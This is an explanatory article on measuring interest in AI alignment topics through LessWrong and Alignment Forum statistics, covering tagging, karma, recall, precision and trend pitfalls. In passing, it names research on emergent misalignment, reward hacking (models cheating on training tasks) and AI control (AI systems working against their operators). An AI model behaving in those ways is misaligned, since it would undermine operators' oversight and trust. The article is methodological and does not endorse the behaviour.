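# LessWrong and Alignment Forum statistics as measures of interest in AI alignment topics

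## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the records they keep

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers mainly worry that a capable system will pursue a rough proxy for the intended goal, or fail in some other unforeseen way, with consequences that grow as the system becomes more powerful.

Much of the discussion about AI alignment takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Both keep public records of each post's date, author, topic labels, reader score and number of replies. These records go back many years and are free to download, so people have used them to chart which alignment topics gain or lose attention. Interpreting these charts requires some knowledge of who writes on the two sites and what their database holds.

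### Two sites, one database

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human reasoning that began in November 2006 with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts became the basis of a new community blog. Its official subject was rationality, meaning the habits of thought that lead to true beliefs and good decisions. The site has always covered alignment alongside rationality and many other subjects.

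Around 2013 LessWrong's best-known writers moved on, Yudkowsky to fan fiction and Scott Alexander to his own blog. By 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, which runs on the same software as LessWrong. A team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017 and relaunched LessWrong on new code later that year. Activity then recovered, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. The team has called itself Lightcone Infrastructure since 2021.

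The Alignment Forum replaced a separate site that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, opened in March 2015 for technical discussion of its own research agenda (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, and by 2018 it was only one of several approaches to alignment. The LessWrong team wanted researchers from the other approaches in the same place, so it built the Alignment Forum, tested it over the summer of 2018 and launched it on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) promised to import everything from the MIRI site. The team had already copied over some older LessWrong posts that seemed to fit, according to LessWrong's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. The Alignment Forum therefore holds posts older than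 itself, and a chart of its early years partly reflects choices about what to import.

Anyone may write for LessWrong, but a moderator reads each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. In the May 2024 version of the *New User's Guide*, the moderators say they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. They move rejected pieces, without the writer's name, to a separate public page. In March 2026 LessWrong tightened its rules on text from large language models. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised must now sit in a block that names the model. Software scores each new post for machine-written prose and automatically rejects those above a threshold, and this check now covers established users as well as new ones. Under an older policy that still applies, an autonomous AI agent's work must have an existing human account as its main author, and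 that account must vouch for the result. The policy makes an exception for an agent that holds little-known information of great importance to humanity's future.

The Alignment Forum is far harder to join. According to AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members could post there without review in August 2021. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited about their work; working on alignment professionally is not enough. An administrator said in the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that the team accepts almost no applications as they arrive and instead invites people in rounds. Non-members can submit a piece to the Alignment Forum, where it waits up to three days for a decision while already visible on LessWrong, or they can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the piece. AI Alignment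 Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still gave the same rules and membership count in November 2026, so the count was five years old by then.

The sites share their code and their database. Every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, but not every LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum. The LessWrong team's post *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) states that the Alignment Forum is a selection of especially good work and does not try to list all AI posts. If LessWrong shows 200 posts on a topic in a year and the Alignment Forum shows 50, the total is 200, because LessWrong's count already includes the 50. For the same reason, a rise on both forums may come from the same posts being counted twice.

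Selection also gives the Alignment Forum its own mix of topics. During the 2018 test, the team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of content, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI averaged 2.2, excluding work unusually relevant to alignment. The sample is small and now old, but forecasting could be scarce on the Alignment Forum simply because the people who choose its content do not want much of it there.

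### What the database holds, and how analysts get it

For each post the database stores these fields, among others:

- the date of publication;
- the author or authors;
- the tags, which are topic labels that users attach and vote on (a post can carry several);
- the karma, a score that sums readers' votes and gives more weight to those of established users;
- the number of votes behind that score;
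- the comments, each with its own date, author and score;
- the incoming links, meaning the places on the forums that link to the post.

A post that appears on both sites has two karma scores. LessWrong displays a main score, which combines votes from both sites, and a separate score from Alignment Forum members. The Alignment Forum displays only the members' score. Anyone who quotes a post's karma has to say which score they mean.

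Most analysts get the data through the site's query interface. It uses GraphQL, a language in which a program names the fields it wants and receives only those. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to choose a type of object, such as posts, pick a "view" (a ready-made filter and sort order), set a limit and list the fields. Its sample query asks for 50 top posts with their titles, dates, authors, karma (the field is called baseScore), vote counts and comment counts. Users cannot write their own filters or sort by a formula that combines several fields, and keyword search runs on a different system. The tutorial is also dated, as its author acknowledged about seven years after writing it. LessWrong now also documents simple web addresses from which a program can read posts, comments, tags and users, with at most 100 items per list.

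Analysts usually get around these limits by downloading everything and filtering it themselves. One such download, made in May 2026 and published as *lesswrong 260509*, contains 45,933 posts by 6,581 authors, along with 906,338 comments. It is a convenient starting point, but it lacks tags and incoming links, so an analyst who wants to count posts by topic must fetch the tags separately or work from the text. It also leaves out drafts, unlisted posts, posts that moderators have not approved, and "shortform", the brief notes that some users write in place of full posts.

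As would be true of almost any download, the dataset's scores are snapshots, and its dates are not always the days on which posts reached the site. The karma of a 2012 post is what it had accumulated by May 2026, which may be very different from what its first readers gave it. The earliest date is 1 January 2005, before LessWrong or even Overcoming Bias existed.

Incoming links are easiest to see on GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer that shows the same posts in a different design and can show only Alignment Forum posts. Below each post, it lists the places that link to it, with the date and score of each. The list under the GraphQL tutorial has 18 entries, of which 11 are comments and 10 come from the EA Forum (some are both). Only three are LessWrong posts, so the tutorial has three pingbacks if the term is limited to links from other posts on the same site, which is the sense closest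 to an academic citation.

### Four meanings of "popular"

Interest is a state of mind, and the forum database records only some of what people do because of it. Any forum number used as evidence of interest is therefore an indicator, a number that stands in for something not directly observed. Whether it is a good indicator depends on which of at least four meanings of "interest" or "popularity" is intended.

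A topic can be popular in four ways. People may write a lot about it, and the obvious indicator of that is the number of posts. Readers may approve of what they find, which karma is meant to capture. People may respond at length, which produces many comments. Later writers may build on it, which should leave pingbacks. The two invented topics in the table below show how easily these four measures diverge.

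| What "popular" means | Forum number | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much is written about it | Posts in the year | 120 | 20 |
| Readers approve of it | Median karma per post | 12 | 55 |
| Readers respond to it | Median comments per post | 6 | 3 |
| Later writers use it | Pingbacks per post after two years | 0.5 | 4 |

If Topic A has more posts and comments but Topic B has more karma and pingbacks, the data cannot show which is more popular without a definition of popularity.

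Posts about AI multiplied on LessWrong from April 2022 onwards. Interest was soaring as measured by post count, but one commenter under *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* described reading almost none of it because there was too much. The same commenter complained that most LessWrong posts, unlike academic papers, do not cite the earlier work they relate to. If that is right, pingback counts leave out many cases where a writer uses an idea from an old post without linking to it.

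Comments have a different weakness, because a few posts attract most of them. In the May 2026 dataset, the mean is 19.7 comments per post and the median is 4. About a quarter of posts have none, and the longest thread has 2,001. One heated argument can raise a small topic's mean for a whole year, so the table uses medians.

### Stock, flow, share, recall and precision

"The number of posts on a topic" can mean either a **stock**, which is all the posts that have ever received a tag, or a **flow**, which is the number published in a stated period. A stock hardly ever falls, so it cannot show a decline in new posts. For example, if a tag has 400 posts at the end of 2024 and 430 at the end of 2025, its stock is 430 and its flow for 2025 is 30. If the flow for 2024 was 90, the number of new posts fell by two thirds while the stock kept rising.

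Batch publishing can also distort flows. On the day the Alignment Forum's test version opened in 2018, a user asked why there were suddenly so many posts. Participants in a MIRI summer programme had spent the day writing up their ideas and had published them all at once. A similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts. A daily or weekly flow would show the 2018 posts as a surge of interest.

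A **share** is a topic's posts divided by all posts in the same period and under the same filter. It corrects for the growth of the site as a whole, but it can fall even when the number of posts on the topic stays the same. LessWrong has a few broad core tags, such as AI, Rationality and World Modeling, and almost every post is meant to carry at least one of them. In 2021 none of them covered more than 30% of posts. In 2022 AI posts rose sharply while posts under the other core tags stayed roughly level, so the other tags' shares fell. For example, suppose 20 of a month's 100 posts concern rationality, a share of 20%. If the next month has 60 more posts on AI and is otherwise the same, the share of rationality drops to 20 out of 160, or 12.5%.

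**Recall** and **precision** measure how well a tag picks out its topic. Recall is the share of posts on the topic that carry the tag, and precision is the share of posts carrying the tag that are on the topic. For example, if 50 posts are about corrigibility (the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down), and 40 posts carry the tag, 30 of which are about corrigibility, then recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%. A tag with poor but steady recall can still give a usable trend, because it misses about the same fraction of posts every year. If recall changes, the number of tagged posts changes even when the number of posts on the topic does not.

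Precision and recall also apply to the Alignment Forum itself, if the whole site is treated as a label for "serious alignment research". Its organisers chose precision. They want members to find only material they are glad to see, and according to the AI Alignment Forum page, this comes "at the expense of some false negatives", meaning good posts that stay on LessWrong alone. A count of Alignment Forum posts therefore measures what its members and moderators let through, and it will understate the amount of alignment work on LessWrong by a margin that depends on how strict they are that year.

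## How posts get their tags, and what a tag count measures

Tags are the only topic labels in the LessWrong database, so most charts of alignment topics start from them. But the site's developers introduced tags, and wrote the tagging rules, to help readers find good posts on a subject years after publication.

### How votes attach a tag

Any user can create a tag or apply one to any post, though LessWrong let only administrators create tags while it was testing the system. According to LessWrong's tagging FAQ, applying a tag counts as an upvote for the tag's relevance to that post. Other users can then vote the relevance up or down, using normal or strong votes that carry the same weight as their votes on posts. The post has the tag as long as the sum of these votes is positive.

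If three users whose votes are worth 2 points each vote for a post's Corrigibility tag, and one established user casts a strong downvote worth 6, the sum is zero and the post loses the tag, although three of the four voters wanted it. Such disagreements are probably rare. A commenter on *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, the team's 2020 appeal for volunteers, described relevance voting as important but underserved. When only one person votes, that person decides whether the post is counted under the tag.

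The relevance score also determines the order of posts on a tag's page, which gives users a second reason to vote. In its early instructions, LessWrong asked users to upvote posts that were especially good examples of a topic, as well as posts to which the tag applied. One early user applied a tag they thought correct, then downvoted it so that the post would not rank above better ones, and the downvote removed the tag.

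The LessWrong team reviews new tags and tagging activity, and deletes duplicate or poor tags. It sometimes overrides the votes, for example when it clarifies what a tag means or splits one tag into two.

In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, where users and developers argued about individual tags, an author who wanted more readers asked whether it was acceptable to add many relevant tags to a post. A team member was uneasy because, when authors gave their own posts many tags, half of the tags tended to seem like a stretch. Tags added for visibility lower precision, probably most for popular topics, where there are more readers to gain.

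### The 2020 drive to tag old posts

LessWrong already had more than ten years of posts when it got a working tag system. In the summer of 2020, the team asked volunteers to tag the older posts, and it put a progress bar on the front page. The bar covered posts with at least 25 karma (4,735 at one point) and counted a post as finished once it had one tag. Volunteers filled the bar in about three weeks. By late August, they had applied 15,440 tags to 8,022 posts, an average of just under two per post.

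The karma threshold favoured newer posts, which needed upvotes from fewer readers before the volunteers were asked to look at them. One developer explained that the site had never recalculated the old votes. An upvote from the original LessWrong still counted for one point, while by 2020 most long-standing users gave two points with a normal vote, and strong votes raised the average to three or four. A score of 25 on an old post was roughly equivalent to 50 on a new one.

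Volunteers could also fill the bar without tagging each post thoroughly. One volunteer worried that a post with one tag would show up as done and nobody would return to add others. The developer who was pushing to complete the bar noted that it was fairly easy to give everything at least a core tag. An old post on corrigibility could therefore have been tagged AI, dropped off the list of unfinished work, and never been tagged Corrigibility. The post would then be missing from a chart of the Corrigibility tag even though it appeared in a chart of the AI tag.

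### Why core tags are more complete than specific ones

LessWrong's core tags were meant to cover every post from the start, and Ruby, in *[Site Meta] Feature Update*, wrote of soon having accurate core tags on all posts. Coverage matters because readers can use these tags to hide or promote subjects on the front page, and someone who has hidden AI will notice every AI post that lacks the tag. Moderators therefore enforce the rule that nearly every post should have a core tag.

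Since January 2023 a language model has applied these tags to new posts. Before that, a post could wait many hours for a human tagger, and in the meantime it appeared in the feeds of people who had chosen not to see it. The model works through a special account called TagWrong, so an analyst can tell from a post's tag history whether the model or a person applied a tag. At its launch it handled Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community. (LessWrong now lists Site Meta with them as a seventh.)

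The developers considered extending the model to more specific tags but did not have the training data. A classifier needs examples of posts that do not belong under a tag as well as posts that do. If a post lacks the Corrigibility tag, someone may have decided that the tag did not fit, or nobody may have considered it, and the developers had no good way to tell which. Outside analysts have the same problem, so they cannot treat a missing tag as a judgement that the post is off topic.

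The team also never asked users to apply specific tags to every relevant post. Its FAQ describes a tag as a curated list for someone interested in the topic. Users need not tag weak posts about the topic or posts that mention it only in passing, and they should almost never tag event announcements. The FAQ also states that "not every post should get tagged." Under these rules, a mediocre post about corrigibility can go without the corrigibility tag. The number of posts under a specific tag is therefore closer to the number of reasonably good posts on the topic that somebody noticed than to the number of all posts on it.

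Even the core tags don't cover every post. As of 22 August 2026, the seven core tags had been applied 46,716 times in total. The May 2026 download already contained almost that many posts, and the site had published more by August, so posts carried at most about one core tag on average. If a fair number of posts carry two, a similar number carry none. Event announcements may account for some of the posts without a core tag.

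The arrival of TagWrong also makes AI tag counts harder to compare over time. If the model is more likely than human taggers to apply the AI tag to an economics post with a few paragraphs on chatbots, the share of posts tagged AI would jump in January 2023 without any change in what people wrote. The team was impressed with the model's accuracy but gave no error rates when announcing it. An analyst could estimate the size of the jump by having a recent model retag posts from the months before and after.

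### The index of August 2026

LessWrong publishes an index of all its tags, with the total number of posts under each from every year of the site. The table below gives the counts for some of the AI-related tags on 22 August 2026. The last column divides each count by the number of posts with the AI tag, on the assumption that nearly all the posts counted also have that tag.

| Tag | Posts | As a share of AI posts |
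|---|---|---|
| AI | 20,017 | 100% |
| AI Risk | 1,572 | 7.9% |
| Interpretability (ML & AI) | 1,493 | 7.5% |
| Language Models (LLMs) | 1,240 | 6.2% |
| AI Governance | 1,132 | 5.7% |
| AI Control | 771 | 3.9% |
| AI Timelines | 552 | 2.8% |
| AI Safety | 99 | 0.5% |
| Emergent Misalignment | 14 | 0.07% |
| AI Alignment | 8 | 0.04% |

The number for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, is plausible. The last three entries look implausible for a site known for its alignment writing, and they have different explanations.

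The AI Alignment tag has eight posts because the AI tag is used instead. When a user asked about the missing tag in *Why is there no tag for AI alignment or AI safety?*, the reply was that the AI tag is the alignment tag, since most discussion of AI on LessWrong concerned alignment and the shorter name fitted better into the site's menus. The system also had no aliases to send people from one name to the other. An early version of LessWrong's *Tag Index* had called the core tag AI Alignment, and as late as October 2022 an editor renamed the AI tag and another changed it back. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia-style page *AI alignment*, last updated in February 2025, may or may not be the entry with eight posts.

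The AI tag is a poor substitute if the question is specifically about alignment. In the tag's description, plex, Ruby and colleagues write that it covers roughly everything from superintelligence to AI governance. Another person who answered the user's question looked at the 15 posts with the highest relevance to the tag and found that about 12 were on alignment, a precision of about 80%. But users had voted those posts to the top as good examples, and posts further down the list include textbook reviews and explanations of how particular neural networks work, so the precision over all 20,017 posts is probably lower.

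**AI Safety** has only 99 posts because few people have used the tag. Even if only a quarter of AI posts, about 5,000, are about AI safety, the tag's recall is at most 2%. A chart of this tag over time would reflect the habits of a few taggers more than interest in AI safety.

**Emergent Misalignment** is harder to judge. The term refers to a finding from early 2025 that a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as computer code with security holes, began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The topic is recent and has a distinctive name that authors tend to put in their titles, so titles offer a check on the tag.

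At least ten LessWrong posts have the phrase "emergent misalignment" in their titles. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports producing the effect in much smaller models, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic result with openly available ones. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025) describes further training that undid the damage. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* replaces the bad data with unusual tastes, and *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* replaces it with swearing. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports an experiment, run in an afternoon, that followed a joke in the comments on the aesthetics post. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* is one of the theoretical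 pieces, and *Open problems in emergent misalignment* lists questions for further work.

Ten is a minimum because the search was incomplete. An analyst can get a full count from GreaterWrong's day-by-day archive of LessWrong posts, which lists each post's title, date, score and number of comments. That count would still miss relevant posts whose titles don't contain the phrase, such as *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which is about whether models that learn to cheat on their training tasks become misaligned more generally.

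So the tag's 14 posts are only a few more than the minimum of ten obtained from titles alone. Low recall is therefore likely but not certain, because the 14 could include all ten. Checking how many of the title matches have the tag would test this. If six of the ten do, the tag's recall among posts with the phrase in the title is 60%. Recall over the whole topic would probably be lower, because posts that name the topic in their titles are the easiest to tag.

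Other topics are divided between several tags. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and communicating information, has two tags, *Information Theory* and *Information theory*, whose names differ only in capitalization. The first has a stub page whose address marks it as part of LessWrong's old wiki. The second has a page by So8res and RobertM, last updated in February 2025, that seems to have come from Arbital, an older site of explanatory articles. The top posts under the two tags are different.

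Adding the counts for two tags counts any post with both tags twice. The number of distinct posts is between the larger count (if every post with the less-used tag also has the other) and the sum of the two counts (if no post has both).

| Overlapping tags | Posts under each | Possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Information Theory; Information theory | 159; 91 | 159 to 250 |
| AI Sentience; AI Consciousness | 131; 21 | 131 to 152 |
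| AI arms race; AI Racing | 17; 10 | 17 to 27 |
| Slowing Down AI; AI Development Pause | 65; 49 | 65 to 114 |
| GPT; ChatGPT | 473; 217 | 473 to 690 |

An analyst can get the exact total by downloading the posts under both tags and removing duplicates. The right way to handle tags with similar but not identical meanings is less clear. For instance, someone could write about slowing AI development without wanting a pause.

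The index also contains a tag named Deleteme, with one post, and another named "level 6 nvq construction", after a British vocational qualification, with none. Staff reviewers evidently miss some junk tags, though they do catch others. For example, a tag page named *AI Safety, AI Alignment, Architecture, Conceptual Framework, Research Proposals*, apparently created when someone entered five topics as one, is gone from the 2026 index.

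### How much of LessWrong is about governance?

AI governance concerns the laws, policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI. The AI governance tag is on 5.7% of AI posts. In an argument about how much LessWrong discusses the subject, one commenter guessed that about 15% of current submissions were about AI governance and outreach. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the tag misses well over half of the governance posts.

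The commenter's 15% was a share of submissions on all subjects. The 1,132 tagged posts are about 2.5% of the roughly 46,000 posts on the site, which makes the gap much larger. Other differences help explain it. The commenter was describing posts at the time, whereas the index covers the site's whole history, including many years when AI was a smaller subject. The commenter also included outreach, which has separate tags on LessWrong, such as AI Safety Public Materials with 260 posts. "Submissions" may also include pieces that moderators rejected.

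The commenter then classified a list of posts with the AI tag by hand and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% were possibly relevant. A second person went through the same list by title and found only 12 to 15% relevant. The percentages suggest a list of about 33 posts, so if it were a random sample, the 34% would have a margin of error of about 16 points. But sampling error cannot explain the disagreement, because both people classified the same posts. The first commenter had counted everything with some bearing on AI policy, including essays by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that were mainly about other things.

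If these percentages held for the whole archive, and every post under AI Governance belonged there, the tag's recall would be about 17% by the first commenter's standard (5.7 divided by 34) and nearly 50% by the second's (5.7 divided by 12). Neither figure is very reliable, because the sample was small and recent. Still, a tag's recall depends heavily on how broadly an analyst defines the topic, and the analyst has to define it before measuring anything.

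### From tag counts to true counts

The number of posts under a tag in a given period is

**tagged posts = true posts × recall + wrongly tagged posts**

where "true posts" are all posts in the period that are really on the topic. Suppose a topic has 100 true posts in one year and 80 the next. In the first year taggers find 40% of them. Then an enthusiast takes an interest in the tag and recall rises to 75%. Nobody applies the tag wrongly in either year.

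| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Recall | 40% | 75% | |
| Tagged posts | 40 | 60 | +50% |

The number of posts about the topic fell by 20%, but the tag count on the chart rose by 50%. A smaller improvement in tagging would also hide the decline. Recall only has to rise by a factor of 1.25, from 40% to 50%, for the tag count to stay at 40.

Wrong tags can make things worse. If people also put the tag on 15 posts about something else in the second year, the count rises to 75 and precision falls from 100% to 80%. An analyst who knows both precision and recall can work backwards:

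**true posts = tagged posts × precision ÷ recall**

For the second year this gives 75 × 0.8 ÷ 0.75, which is 80.

A topic's tag count can also fall while the number of posts about it rises. Volunteers apply most of the specific tags, and the number of volunteers may not grow with the number of posts. If a topic grows from 100 posts to 150 while the share that gets tagged falls from 60% to 30%, its tag count drops from 60 to 45. This could well have happened to some alignment topics after 2022, when AI posts multiplied.

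Recall also changes after publication, because people keep tagging old posts. For example, the activity log for LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* tag shows that the researcher Steven Byrnes added it to the first post of one of his older series. The latest year in a chart has had the least time to receive late tags, so its count may be low for that reason alone, and may be higher in a chart made two years later.

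A tag's count also depends on when the tag was created. Around Christmas 2022, an editor of LessWrong's list of concepts noted that many important tags were new that year and added a batch of them to the list, including Deceptive Alignment, Eliciting Latent Knowledge and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers). Posts on these subjects could be older than the tags, and a developer had warned in 2020 that old posts do not reliably receive new tags. If a chart of posts tagged Deceptive Alignment rises steeply in 2022, people may have been writing more about the topic or may have just started using the tag.

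An analyst can avoid the tags altogether by [finding topics in the text of the posts](), though that method makes errors of its own.

### Drift, merging and renaming

Many people apply a tag based on its name, without reading the description, so its meaning gradually moves away from what its creator intended. LessWrong's FAQ calls this drift. A team member gave the example of the Biology tag, which users had put on anything that involved a biological system, even if a biologist would have had no interest in it. These extra posts made the tag less precise by its creator's definition, but they also raised its count, so a chart of the tag would appear to show the subject growing.

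The boundary between the AI and AI Risk tags has been vague since the early days of tagging. One user complained that there seemed to be no consistent policy for tagging technical work on AI safety. The reply was that all of it should have the AI tag, but only posts explicitly about risk should also have AI Risk. A mathematical post about agents that model one another might matter to alignment but not qualify for the AI Risk tag. The 1,572 posts tagged AI Risk therefore can't substitute for the missing count of alignment posts.

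A single decision can suddenly change a tag's count. In the same discussion, someone asked whether every chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's serial novel, should have the Fiction tag. The first answer was no, and a volunteer removed the tag from the later chapters of two other stories to match. Then opinion shifted, and the volunteer tagged every chapter of all three. This added more than a hundred existing posts to Fiction. Because a chart places posts by their publication dates, the increase appears in the years when the chapters came out.

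Splitting a tag has similar effects. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out, and logical induction is one formal theory for handling it. LessWrong had a tag only for the theory, so a user created a broader one, Logical Uncertainty, and copied every post from the old tag into it. The new tag therefore included posts older than the tag itself. The old tag still included posts that did not belong there, and its count would fall when someone removed them. In the 2026 index, Logical Uncertainty has 84 posts and Logical Induction has 48.

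Proposed tag mergers often don't happen. In the early discussions, a user suggested merging Good Explanations into Distillation & Pedagogy, but six years later both still exist, with 22 and 202 posts. The editor who updated the concept list at Christmas 2022 considered merging ChatGPT into GPT. Those tags are also still separate, so anyone studying interest in OpenAI's chatbots has to decide whether to combine them.

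A renamed tag keeps its posts, and by default its old web address leads to the new one. But renaming can mislead anyone who compares tag lists from different years. A version of LessWrong's AI page from around the end of 2022 lists Transparency / Interpretability, SERI MATS (a training programme for alignment researchers) and Impact Measures. The closest entries in 2026 are Interpretability (ML & AI), MATS Program and Impact Regularization. The old page also lists Restrain AI Development, which might correspond to AI Development Pause or to Slowing Down AI. Impact Regularization has 63 posts in 2026, but an analyst who matched the two lists by exact name would find none under Impact Measures and might conclude that people had stopped writing about the topic.

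## Measuring a topic's rise or fall in posts

In LessWrong's index of August 2026, the Covid-19 tag has 959 posts and AI Control has 771. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to work against their operators, and it is a much newer subject on the site than the pandemic. Covid-19 ranks higher because each figure is a cumulative total, which includes every post from the years when a topic was active. If nobody wrote about Covid-19 again and AI Control gained 20 posts a month, Covid-19 would still be ahead nine months later.

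A topic's total number of posts also doesn't show when they were written. Iterated Amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly, has 72 posts. The total would be the same whether people wrote nine a year for eight years or nearly all of them in the first two, but the topic would have declined only in the second case.

### From a stock to a flow

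One way to estimate how many new posts a topic received is to subtract its tag's post count in an old copy of the index from the count in a newer one. If a tag had 60 posts one August and 72 the next, the difference is 12. But some of those 12 may be old posts that were tagged only recently, and any posts that lost the tag reduce the difference. It is safer to download every post under the tag with its publication date and count the posts in each month or year, because posts tagged late are then counted in the period when they were published.

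For example, LessWrong (2025) lists 50 posts from 27 to 30 June 2025. Going by their titles, 28 are about AI, although two of these are debatable (one is about hiring an "AI artist" and the other about the effects of talking to "robots" too much).

| Day | All posts | AI posts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 June | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Saturday 28 June | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Sunday 29 June | 11 | 6 | 55% |
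| Monday 30 June | 19 | 11 | 58% |

The daily number of AI posts nearly quadrupled between Saturday and Monday, most likely because people post less at weekends. Monthly or yearly totals smooth out most of this variation, provided the last period is complete. For example, a chart drawn in August that treats the current year as a full one will show almost every topic falling.

### Counts and shares

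Suppose a forum has 300 posts one year and 900 the next, and the number of posts on an AI topic rises from 30 to 45. Suppose also that 210 posts each year are about subjects other than AI, so all the growth is in AI posts.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on the topic | 30 | 45 | +50% |
| All posts | 300 | 900 | +200% |
| Share of all posts | 10% | 5% | −50% |
| AI posts | 90 | 690 | +667% |
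| Share of AI posts | 33% | 6.5% | −80% |

The number of posts on the topic grew by half, while its share of all posts on the site fell by half and its share of AI posts fell by four fifths. The count measures how much people are writing about the topic, and the shares measure how prominent it is on the site or within AI posts. The shares could have fallen this much even if everyone who wrote about the topic in Year 1 wrote just as much about it in Year 2, with newcomers adding 15 posts on the topic and 585 on other things.

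On a shrinking forum, a topic's share of posts can instead exaggerate its growth. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers and AI, reports how many posts a keyword filter for AI matched on r/teenagers, a large section of the discussion site Reddit. The filter matched 9,317 of 2,159,123 posts (0.43%) from 2023 to 2025 and 3,007 of 278,468 (1.08%) in the first seven months of 2026, a share 2.5 times as high.

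The two periods differ in length, so the counts need to be compared per month. AI posts rose 66%, from about 259 a month to 430, while all posts fell from about 60,000 a month to 40,000. If the forum had stayed at its earlier size, 430 AI posts a month would have been only about 0.72% of all posts.

### Smoothed shares

Monthly figures for a small topic fluctuate a lot, so analysts often plot a moving average, in which each point is the mean of several neighbouring periods. This makes a slow trend easier to see but its timing harder to pinpoint. If a topic has 4, 4, 16, 4 and 4 posts in five successive months, a three-month average shows three months at 8 instead of one busy month. A centred average, which uses the months on both sides, makes the rise appear to begin a month early. A trailing average, which uses only the current month and earlier ones, makes it appear to last two months too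 long.

There are also two ways to average shares across days. Suppose one day has 2 posts, 1 of them on the topic, and another day has 20 posts, 2 of them on the topic. The daily shares are 50% and 10%, and their mean is 30%. Combining the days gives 3 posts out of 22, or about 14%. Combining the days is usually better, because averaging the daily shares gives a post on a quiet day more weight than a post on a busy one.

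### Overlapping tags and karma filters

Because a post can carry several tags, the shares of different topics can add up to more than 100%, and one topic's share can rise without another's falling. Overlap can also reverse a trend. If two tags cover one subject and taggers start using both more often, the tags' combined count can rise even as the number of posts on the subject falls.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
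|---|---|---|
| Posts with tag A | 40 | 50 |
| Posts with tag B | 40 | 50 |
| Posts with both | 10 | 40 |
| Distinct posts | 70 | 60 |

Each tag grew by 25%, but the number of posts on the subject fell from 70 to 60. Counting each post once, however many of the tags it has, avoids this problem. An analyst comparing many topics at once can instead split each post equally among its tags, so that a post with four tags adds a quarter of a post to each.

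Many analysts also leave out posts below some minimum karma, to get rid of spam and posts that nobody read. The choice of minimum can matter a good deal, as it does for the 50 posts from June 2025:

| Minimum karma | All posts | AI posts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| 30 | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| 50 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The counts in the bottom rows are tiny, so another week might look different. A chart that includes only posts above a high minimum score shows what readers liked, so it can change when readers' tastes change, even if writers keep covering the same topics. Because LessWrong votes have gained weight over the years, a fixed minimum also inflates recent counts for all topics, though it should distort each topic's share of posts less.

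### The general decline before 2015

In 2014 a LessWrong user charted activity in the site's Discussion section, which was for less polished posts. The number of posts had been falling since 2011, although the trend over the final year was less clear. The total karma readers gave each month had also fallen.

The user doubted that people were writing fewer but better posts, because average karma per post had stayed fairly steady. Steady karma does not fully rule this out, since the average depends both on how many people read the posts and on how much they like them. If the number of readers fell by 30% and each was 43% more likely to upvote a given post, the average would not change. The user had expected fewer visitors to lower the average, and concluded from its steadiness that the number of posts had fallen more steeply than the number of visitors.

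The charts left out every post with zero or negative karma. As voters became scarcer, more posts would have stayed at zero and disappeared from the charts, so they may overstate the fall. They also covered only one section of one site and did not separate posts by topic.

A topic's post count can fall simply because the whole site has fewer posts. Most topics probably had fewer posts in 2014 than in 2011, because LessWrong as a whole did. To show that interest in a particular topic, such as decision theory, had fallen, an analyst would need to show that posts about it declined faster than posts on other topics.

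### The AI surge of 2022

In the autumn of 2022, when LessWrong was growing again, Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team published *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. Arnold charted the monthly number of posts with each core tag over roughly the previous two years, including all posts with karma of zero or more. He found that no core tag was on more than 30% of posts in 2021, and that AI posts surged from April 2022 while most other core tags stayed level.

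With a higher karma minimum, AI's share was higher still. This helps explain the complaint that prompted the analysis, that AI posts often filled almost the whole front page. The front page favours posts with high karma, so a topic that does well with voters takes up a larger share of the front page than of posts overall.

Plotting counts was a good choice here. A chart of shares would have shown rationality declining, and readers might have concluded that AI was displacing it. The counts suggest that AI posts added to the total without replacing posts on other topics. But posts can carry two core tags, so if more of the rationality posts in 2022 were also about AI, the number unrelated to AI could have fallen while the total under the Rationality tag stayed level.

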